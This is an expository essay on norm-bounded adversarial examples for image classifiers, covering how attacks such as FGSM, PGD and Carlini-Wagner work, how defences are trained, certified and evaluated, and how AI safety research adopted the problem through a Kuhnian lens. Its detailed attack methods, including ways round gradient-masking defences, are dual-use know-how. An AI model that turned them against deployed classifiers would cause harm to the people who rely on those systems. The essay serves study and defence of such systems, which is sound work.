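# Norm-bounded adversarial examples as a local paradigm that AI safety research borrowed

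## Small perturbations, norm balls and Kuhn's idea of normal science

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a viewer notices nothing, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly now gives it a wrong label, such as "ostrich". From about 2014, a large literature grew up around one version of the problem, in which the attacker may change any image by up to a small fixed amount and the defender must build a classifier that still labels it correctly. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, cite a conservative estimate that the number of papers on adversarial robustness would pass 8,000 by 2024.

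AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, adopted much of this work. It gave the field an unusually well-defined problem, with a formula, standard attacks, rules of evaluation and eventually a public leaderboard. In those respects it resembles what the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called normal science, in which specialists solve puzzles within a framework they do not question (*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, 1962). People disagree about whether the resemblance goes deeper, and whether the formulation helped safety researchers or distracted them.

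### The 2013 result

An image classifier is a function that maps a picture's pixel values to one of a fixed set of labels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write it as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, where m is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and k is the number of labels. A loss is a non-negative number that measures how badly the classifier's output fits a given label. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the correct labels, whereas an attacker changes the picture and keeps the weights fixed.

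Given an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length such that the classifier f gave f(x + r) = l and x + r was still a valid image. Because the exact answer is very hard to compute for a neural network, they used a standard numerical optimiser to minimise a weighted sum, c|r| + loss(x + r, l), and tuned c to find a small change that produced the wrong label.

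The search succeeded on every sample tried, in every network studied. One was AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet classified all the altered pictures as ostriches, and the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was 0.0065. If that figure is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, the measure used elsewhere in the paper, it is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

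The experiments on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, make it unlikely that just any disturbance would have fooled these classifiers. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, designed changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a larger standard deviation, 0.1, caused the same network no errors on the same kind of images, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 4.3%. Even at a standard deviation of 1, where a person could hardly read the digits, accuracy was 51%.

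Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether each adversarial example exploits an accident of one training run. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on them. Images made to fool a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the second. When they enlarged the changes to an average of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. This effect, which researchers call transfer, was far from complete, but the two networks shared some errors despite having no training images in common.

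### Norms, balls and budgets

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use the broad definition of "adversarial example" given at the head of this section, which depends on the attacker's intention. They observe that much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a restricted, often small, change to an input that the model had handled correctly.

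Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with an Lp norm. For a change r with entries r₁ to rₘ, the Lp norm is the p-th root of |r₁|ᵖ + … + |rₘ|ᵖ. L0, which counts the changed entries, is not strictly a norm, but researchers treat it as one of the family. The table applies four cases, including L0, to two changes to an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers.

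| Norm | What it measures | Every value changed by 8/255 | One value changed by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values changed | 3,072 | 1 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 1.74 | 1 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |

The faint change spread over the whole picture is about thirty times smaller than the single altered value under L∞, but larger under the other three measures. The choice of p therefore determines which changes count as small.

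The norm ball around an image x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x under the chosen norm, where ε is the attacker's budget. On CIFAR-10 the usual L∞ budget is 8/255. Mangal and colleagues define a classifier F as ε-locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. This requires only that the label stay the same, so a classifier can be locally robust at an image it labels wrongly. To summarise a defence in one number, researchers use robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack may find more errors.

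Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a given wrong label. In the later standard form, the size of the change is fixed and the attacker looks for any point in the ball that produces an error. The problem also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and colleagues add where the attacker's starting input comes from and which side moves first. In the norm-bounded problem, the defender first publishes a classifier. The attacker then receives a random test image, may move it anywhere inside the ball, and wins with any wrong label. Gilmer and colleagues call this an untargeted attack; a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. The attacker usually knows the weights and the defence, which makes the attack white-box. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

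The formulation assumes that the correct label is the same everywhere in the ball. According to Mangal and colleagues, researchers originally kept the ball small so that people could not perceive the change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a more technical argument. An 8-bit image discards all information finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller differences. This argument does not cover a budget of 8/255, which is eight such steps. At that size, the assumption depends on the simpler claim that a person would still give the image the same label.

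### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with arithmetic that applies to the simplest classifiers. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results into a score, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. Suppose also that it has 3,072 inputs and that every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can lower the score most by reducing every input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raising every input that has a negative weight by the same amount.

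Each input then lowers the score by 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.0006, which is negligible. But together the 3,072 inputs lower it by about 1.93. In general, the largest possible shift is ε‖w‖₁, the budget times the L1 norm of the weights, and here ‖w‖₁ = 3,072 × 0.02 = 61.44.

Now let a coin toss decide the direction in which each input moves. The changes are exactly as large as before, but most of them cancel. The average shift is zero and its standard deviation is ε × 0.02 × √3,072, or about 0.035. The designed change is √3,072 times as large, a factor of about 55. An image with a score of +1 ends at −0.93 under the attack and becomes a "dog", whereas random signs would need a draw 29 standard deviations from the mean to do the same. (The sums ignore the fact that pixel values cannot leave the range from 0 to 1.)

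With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the worst-case shift is εmn. It grows in proportion to n, while the random shift grows only with √n. A picture twice as wide and twice as high has 12,288 values, and with weights of the same size, the worst-case shift becomes 7.71 and the random shift 0.07. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues say that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. If the average weight instead shrank in proportion to 1/n, the worst-case shift would not change.

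Real data behave in much the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. Adversarial perturbations with an L∞ budget of 0.25, which leave such digits easy for people to read, raised the error rate to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close to it, because engineers choose components that behave almost linearly and so are easier to train. If that is right, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows which way to change each pixel value to raise the loss, can stand in for the weights. A single step along the signs of its entries should then produce most of the increase in loss that the budget allows. On MNIST, at the same budget of 0.25, such a step made a maxout network (a neural network built from piecewise-linear units) misclassify 89.4% of the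 images. Training a network of this type on images with randomly chosen changes of ±0.25 left its error rate under the attack at 86.2%. This fits the cancellation in the worked example, because noise hardly ever points in the harmful direction, so training on noise hardly ever exposes the network to changes in that direction.

These results show that a linear approximation is good enough to construct attacks, but they don't establish that linearity causes adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" and proposed a rival. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested the linearity assumption directly. The networks it studied divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one, so if the linear explanation were strictly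 true, an image and its adversarial counterpart should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the adversarial direction was markedly more non-linear than a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, but a looser version may still hold, because a network's output could still change fairly steadily along a direction even if its slope shifts slightly many times.

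Other explanations have not won general acceptance either. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples form pockets of very low probability that lie near every image, much as rational numbers lie near every real number. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that later work undermined this theory by finding whole regions of adversarial examples rather than isolated points. It also describes another explanation, that models rely on features that do predict the label but that a small change can disturb. In 2023, after researchers had worked on the problem for a decade, Mangal and colleagues wrote that a full understanding was still out of reach.

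### Kuhn's vocabulary

Kuhn defines normal science as research "firmly based upon one or more past scientific achievements" that a community accepts, for a time, as the foundation of its further work. He calls such an achievement a paradigm if it is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from competing approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do.

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely, as critics told him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes a broad sense from a narrow one. In the broad sense, a paradigm is all the theories, instruments, values and techniques that a community is committed to. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a concrete solved problem that later researchers use as a model, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions. An exemplar suggests new problems and ways to approach them, and it sets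 the standard for judging solutions. Scientists can share an exemplar without agreeing on theory, and Kuhn held that they can also disagree, sometimes without noticing, about what makes it a paradigm.

Kuhn calls the problems of normal science puzzles. A puzzle, in his sense, has an assured solution and rules that limit which solutions count and how one may reach them. A jigsaw whose pieces are drawn at random from two different boxes is not a puzzle, because it may have no solution, and so failing at it proves nothing about anyone's skill. The most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or designing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles either. Kuhn uses the moon's motion to show why the rules matter. Eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive the observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravitation at short distances. In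 Kuhn's view, that would have defined a new puzzle and left the old one unsolved. The others kept the rules, and in 1750 one of them found out how to apply them successfully.

Kuhn thought this narrowness was useful. By drastically restricting what its adherents look at, a paradigm makes them study some part of nature in a depth they would otherwise never reach. But he also thought a paradigm could insulate a community from socially important problems that nobody can state in its terms.

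An anomaly is a finding that violates the expectations a paradigm has created. Scientists normally set an anomaly aside, or explain it away if they can, rather than abandon the paradigm over it. A crisis begins when troublesome anomalies accumulate and many scientists lose confidence in the paradigm. They then propose more and more competing versions of it, and, in Kuhn's account, the rules of puzzle-solving loosen in ways that eventually allow a new paradigm to emerge. Kuhn calls the replacement of the old paradigm by the new one a scientific revolution.

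A field is preparadigmatic before it has its first paradigm. Kuhn's main illustrations are optics before Newton and the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. With no common body of belief to build on, each writer on optics started again from the foundations and wrote as much to answer the other schools as to explain nature. Benjamin Franklin's theory united the students of electricity, mainly because it succeeded in explaining the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. The theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but on Kuhn's account a first paradigm has to look better than its competitors and need not explain everything.

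People who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend, often call their field preparadigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki entry by Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, explains the label as the lack of any generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. It adds that researchers do broadly agree on the cluster of phenomena for which they want a paradigm. More recent work casts some doubt on even that agreement. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three concepts of alignment, each with its own research programme, and argue that a realistic measure can advance alignment in one sense and set it back in another. Theirs is a position paper and does not survey researchers' opinions. Kuhn was writing about the natural sciences, as a Routledge guide to his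 book points out, so applying his terms to alignment extends them.

A field without a paradigm may still contain well-organised specialties. Kuhn allowed for paradigms of very different scope. Science as a whole seemed to him a "rather ramshackle structure", in which neighbouring groups learn from different solved problems. He tells of an investigator who asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because helium behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, but the physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum.

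"Local paradigm" here means a shared problem, with its exemplars and standards, that organises one specialty while the wider field has no paradigm. This goes a step beyond Kuhn. The physicist and chemist in Kuhn's example belonged to mature sciences and had much of their training in common, whereas specialists in a local paradigm lack that shared background.

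## The standard methods and the rules for testing them

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers studying norm-bounded adversarial examples settled on an objective, a standard attack, a way of training against that attack, methods for proving robustness, and a shared test. Most later papers use these tools or try to improve one of them.

### One objective for attack and defence

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where x is an image and y its correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to let an attacker change each image before the loss is computed:

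min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the expected value over images and labels, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, which was the L∞ ball in the paper's experiments. The inner maximum is the largest loss the attacker can cause while the weights are fixed. The defender chooses the weights to minimize the average of these largest losses, which is the outer minimum.

Ordinary training and min-max training can lead to different classifiers. Suppose classifier A has an average loss of 0.1 on unchanged images and 3.0 at the worst points in their norm balls, while B has 0.4 and 0.9. B is better under the min-max objective, even though A is better under the ordinary one.

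Others had already written down versions of this formula, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions, which began in 1939. It was attractive because it does not depend on any particular attack. Earlier defences often aimed to stop the attacks then known, and a new attack could make them worthless. If the min-max value is close to zero, almost no allowed change can fool the classifier, whatever method the attacker uses. Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a realistic network, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball, so attackers and defenders approximate it.

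### From one gradient step to PGD

The cheapest approximation is the single step along the gradient's signs, which Goodfellow and colleagues called the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient only once, at the original image. The resulting step is the best possible attack if the network is linear across the ball. Otherwise the gradient may change along the way, and the step may produce a weaker attack.

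Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh each time. For an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the ball by resetting any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value. Do the same for any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
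5. Repeat from step 2 for a chosen number of steps.

(Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss. The "descent" is on its negative.)

An image with only two pixels shows the difference. Let both pixels have the value 0.50, and let the classifier answer "cat", which is correct, if its score is positive and "dog" otherwise. If the attacker changes the first pixel by u and the second by v, the score is

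s = 1 − 10u − v + 40uv

The original image therefore scores 1. The budget is 0.10, and the attacker raises the loss by lowering the score.

At the original image, a small increase in either pixel lowers the score. The one-step attack therefore raises both by 0.10, which gives (0.60, 0.60) and a score of 0.3, so the classifier still answers "cat". The attack fails because of the term 40uv, which means that raising the second pixel increases the score once the first has risen by more than 0.025. PGD can adjust to this change. The table shows its steps from a random start at (0.47, 0.52) with a step size of 0.04.

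| Step | Direction of the move | Pixel values after projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.47, 0.52) | 1.256 |
| 1 | up, up | (0.51, 0.56) | 0.864 |
| 2 | up, up | (0.55, 0.60) | 0.600 |
| 3 | up, down | (0.59, 0.56) | 0.256 |
| 4 | up, down | (0.60, 0.52) | 0.060 |
| 5 | up, down | (0.60, 0.48) | −0.060 |
| 6 | up, down | (0.60, 0.44) | −0.180 |
| 7 | up, down | (0.60, 0.40) | −0.300 |

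At step 4 the first pixel would have reached 0.63, so the projection returns it to 0.60. The label changes at step 5. The final point is the worst in the ball, because with this formula the lowest score must lie at one of the four corners, and the other three have positive scores. A real image has thousands of pixel values and a much more complicated score, so an attacker who runs PGD doesn't know how close the result is to the worst point.

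To test PGD indirectly, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at points that were far apart, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not find much better points than PGD does, so they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The evidence is also limited because 100,000 runs of one algorithm reveal little about what a differently designed gradient attack would find.

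### Putting the attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training applies the min-max objective directly. For each batch of training images, the defender runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images instead of the originals.

It isn't obvious that this update reduces the min-max objective, because changing the weights also moves the worst point. Danskin's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the gradient at the exact worst point does give a direction that lowers the objective. Real networks don't meet these conditions, because their loss is not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate worst point. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

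The main drawback of adversarial training is the computation it requires. On CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Each step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, and so does the weight update. Adversarial training therefore needs eight pairs of passes per batch where ordinary training needs one, so a run that would take one day takes about eight.

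Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unchanged images, from 95.2% to 87.3% for the CIFAR-10 network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, even though the same networks classified accurately with ordinary training. A boundary that separates whole balls has to be more complicated than one that separates single points, and Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust classification requires a larger network.

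Training with the one-step attack instead of PGD would reduce the computation to two pairs of forward and backward passes per training step. This failed at large perturbation budgets because the one-step attack produces a narrow range of changes, and the networks learned to handle those without becoming robust to PGD.

The CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% against PGD with twenty steps. The network was the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the strength of the attack. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 89.3% against the strongest attack tried (PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts).

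### The Carlini–Wagner attack and the choice of norms

A year earlier, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had approached the attacker's problem from the other side. PGD fixes the size of the change and maximises the loss. Their attack fixes the wrong label t and looks for the smallest change that produces it, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. In its L2 form it minimises

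‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The function f measures how far the target label's score is below the highest score among the other labels. These raw scores, called logits, are what the network converts into probabilities with a final operation called softmax. If Z_t is the target's logit and Z_other is the highest of the others, f is Z_other − Z_t when that difference is positive and zero otherwise. Once f reaches zero, only the size of the change matters, so the attack makes the change smaller instead of making the network more confident in its error. A binary search finds a suitable value of the constant c. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies in that range for any number w, and searches over w.

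Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f, and the best needed changes only about a third as large as the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier papers had most often recommended, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to a label. Their new L0 and L2 attacks succeeded on every image, with changes two to ten times smaller than those of the best published attacks.

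Carlini and Wagner used the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces, and makes the second network's logits about a hundred times larger. In their experiments, the logits' average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. With logits that large, softmax gives the winning label a probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. Attacks that followed this gradient had no direction to move in, even though adversarial examples still existed. The new attack worked on the logits themselves and again succeeded on every image. Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking, because the defence hides the gradient without removing the network's errors.

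The paper also helped establish the norms that later researchers used. It gave attacks for L0, L2 and L∞ and compared each with earlier work under the same norm. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, recalls that several earlier papers had never defined a "close" image or had used unusual distances, and credits the paper with a large part in making these norms standard. The paper itself adopted the three norms largely because others had. It described no distance as a perfect measure of what people perceive and left the search for a better one to future work.

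PGD nevertheless became the more common attack. Carlini himself judged the 2016 attack too complicated. It ran up to 10,000 gradient steps for each of twenty values of c, and plain gradient descent works almost as well. A fixed perturbation budget also makes defences easier to compare, because the attack either succeeds or fails on each test image and the overall result is a percentage.

### Why attacks give upper bounds and proofs give lower ones

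Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss an error that exists. A proof guarantees that no allowed change to an image alters the classifier's label, but an image without a proof may still be safe. The share of images that are correctly labeled and have a proof is therefore a lower bound.

Suppose an attack leaves 600 of 1,000 test images correctly classified, and a proof method certifies 350 of those 600. The true robust accuracy then lies between 35% and 60%, and the status of the other 250 images is unknown. A stronger attack or a better proof method would narrow this range.

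An exact method would close the gap, but the ball contains too many images to test one at a time. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels in an 8-bit picture (the original, eight above and eight below), so the ball can contain as many as 17³⁰⁷² images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰.

Exact methods use the network's structure instead. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which state each unit is in, the whole network is linear and the question is easy to answer. But 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 10³⁰, and each further unit may double the number. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids much of this work by splitting the problem into cases only when necessary. In tests on a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance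 system, the solver handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. This helps with small networks, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially with the number of units.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that no exact method had yet worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual units). Even at that size, exact methods worked only if training had restricted what the network could express. Most certified defences therefore use conservative methods, which may fail to certify a safe image. Some follow the ball through the network layer by layer and keep an outer estimate of the values each layer could produce. In large networks, these estimates tend to become too loose to be useful.

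### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues used a method called randomised smoothing, which doesn't require analysing the inside of the network. Its earlier proponents had proved weaker guarantees for it. The method works with any classifier f. Given an image x, it makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, and uses f to label them all. The smoothed classifier g gives x the label that f gives most often. A small change to x barely alters the collection of noisy copies, so it can't alter the vote much either.

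The theorem makes this exact. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then no change with Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter g's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

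The reason is easiest to see with two labels, "cat" and "dog". f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", but we don't know where in the space of images the other 10% lie. In the worst case for the defender, a flat boundary runs straight across the attacker's path, with every "dog" on the far side. Since 90% of the noise falls on the near side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, a distance of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. An attacker who moves the image by less than this still leaves more than half of the noisy copies on the "cat" side. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius can't be made larger without knowing more about f, because if f has this flat boundary, the smoothed classifier's answer changes just beyond that radius.

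The guarantee is for the L2 norm, and it covers much less under L∞. On CIFAR-10, a change of L2 length 0.64 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values alters each by just under 3/255. The corners of the usual L∞ ball, where every value changes by 8/255, are at an L2 distance of 1.74 from the original image. To certify that whole ball with σ = 0.5, f would have to give the same label to about 99.975% of the noisy copies.

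Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. This took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Sampling also limits the radius to about 3.8σ, because the lower limit for p_A is only about 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. The defender has to train f on noisy images to get useful certificates.

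The method's advantage is that f can be any classifier of any size. In 2019, it was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. On a sample of 500 images, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% as correct and safe within an L2 radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was 67% accurate on unchanged images. At a radius of 3, the certified share was 12%. Later researchers added adversarial training to it and tried noise of other shapes to certify regions other than L2 balls. Some also proved limits on the method, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) recounts.

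### The 2019 guidelines

Certificates were too weak or took too much computation for most purposes, so researchers still judged most defences by whether they survived attacks, and they could easily attack their own defences badly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) set out rules for testing defences properly. Its nine authors included Goodfellow and Mądry, whose attacks were widely used.

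The rules for testing begin with the threat model. Every defence needs a stated one, because otherwise nobody can test the claims made for it. The threat model should assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a small secret that is easy to replace, such as noise drawn afresh for each prediction. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should remain secure even if its design is public.

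The rule also applies to attackers. If a defence claims to resist L2 changes of length up to 1.5, an attack breaks it only by finding changes within that length that cause errors. Showing that the model fails against L∞ changes of 0.1 is useful research, in their view, but it doesn't refute the claim. The rule made results comparable and gave the field a clear test for when a defence had failed, but it also meant that a defence could still count as unbroken however many attacks succeeded outside the stated limit.

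Their central requirement is adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test. Existing attacks were tuned on existing defences, so a new defence may stop them by accident, as distillation did. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value before classifying the image. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. An adaptive attacker still rounds when computing the prediction, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged. This gradient is approximate but often good enough to find errors. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

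The guidelines also list sanity checks. An evaluation that fails one of them probably has a weak attack, whatever the merits of the defence:

- Many-step attacks should beat one-step attacks, because they can do everything a single step can.
- A larger budget should never lower the attack's success rate, since a larger ball contains the smaller one.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, because the white-box attacker has strictly more information. If an attack without gradients does better, the defence is probably masking them.
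- Doubling the number of steps should make no further difference. If it does, the attack had not finished.
- With a large enough budget, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.

The last check works because an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, after which no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that tested its defence only with the one-step attack and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

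Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to treat the list as proof of quality. They thought some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy every item, and they knew of strong ones, including adversarial training with PGD, that did not. They asked researchers to make a sincere attempt to break their own defences, which takes skill and time and is hard for reviewers to verify. They also found few independent checks, counting about one paper that re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

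### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020) tried to automate part of this work in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They thought that even researchers who followed the guidelines could make mistakes, because they had to adjust each attack's settings for every new defence. Their solution, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

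- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and pauses at set points to check progress. If fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with a different loss and aims in turn at nine wrong labels, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
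- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels, in contrast to the highest loss inside a fixed ball. It also tries nine targets.
- Square Attack is a black-box attack. It alters square patches at random, keeps the alterations that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. Because it uses no gradient, gradient masking doesn't affect it.

The second attack uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, which addresses the problem that distillation had exposed. For a correctly classified image, the loss is −(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃), where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits in descending order. Logits of 10, 6 and 2 give −4/8 = −0.5. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the predictions stay the same and the loss is still −400/800 = −0.5. The cross-entropy gradient, by contrast, depends on how far the correct label's probability is from 1. For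 a classifier with only these three labels, that distance is about 0.018 before the multiplication and too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent afterwards.

Croce and Hein compared these choices on 43 defended models. The best version of fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Making the step size automatic reduced this to 54.00%, and changing the loss as well reduced it to 48.53%, so most of the improvement came from the loss. The attack with both changes still uses only gradients, but it found errors in about six more images per hundred than fixed-step PGD did. This is evidence against a strong reading of the conjecture that PGD is a universal first-order attack.

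AutoAttack's fixed settings make it easy to compare models, but also mean it is not an adaptive attack. Croce and Hein proposed it only as a "minimal test" that any new defence should pass. A defence can pass and still be weak, particularly if its designers adjusted it until AutoAttack failed.

The leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (2020) uses AutoAttack as its standard test. A fixed set of attacks may fail on some models that aren't robust, and the leaderboard deals with this partly by restricting entry. A model must have gradients with respect to its input that are not generally zero, give the same output every time it receives the same image, and make predictions without running an optimisation procedure. These rules exclude defences that quantise the input in a way that blocks gradients, for example by rounding it, and defences that first "purify" each image by searching for a cleaner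 version. They also exclude defences that add random noise at prediction time, including randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over predictions on noisy copies of the image. Some of the excluded defences may work, but their scores would not be comparable with the rest.

The leaderboard also accepts results from stronger attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that by 2022 it covered more than 120 models and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy any known attack had achieved. An adaptive attack can therefore correct a score after publication. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

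## How AI safety research took the problem over

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post by Goodfellow and five co-authors, called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could work on in the short term and that was hard enough to need a serious effort. The post contrasted this with the problem people usually associate with AI safety, which is ensuring that agents far more intelligent than humans behave as their designers intended. Nobody had such an agent to experiment on in 2017, but anyone could download an image classifier and make it fail. These failures showed that even simple algorithms behaved in ways their designers had not intended. OpenAI asked machine-learning researchers to help close the gap between what designers intend and what algorithms do.

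The wording may echo *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed five practical research problems about accidents, such as how to avoid harmful side effects. That paper similarly aimed to turn a distant worry into work that researchers could start immediately.

Other groups also treated adversarial examples as part of safety. *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* (2017) applied existing attacks to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to earn a reward, and still assumed that the attacker makes only small changes to the input. One change too faint for a person to see made an agent playing the video game Pong move its paddle down when it should have moved up. Krakovna (2017) reported on new attacks in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of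 advanced technology. She worried that the attacks could stop self-driving cars from recognising pedestrians. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, included adversarial examples in its series of briefs on key concepts in AI safety.

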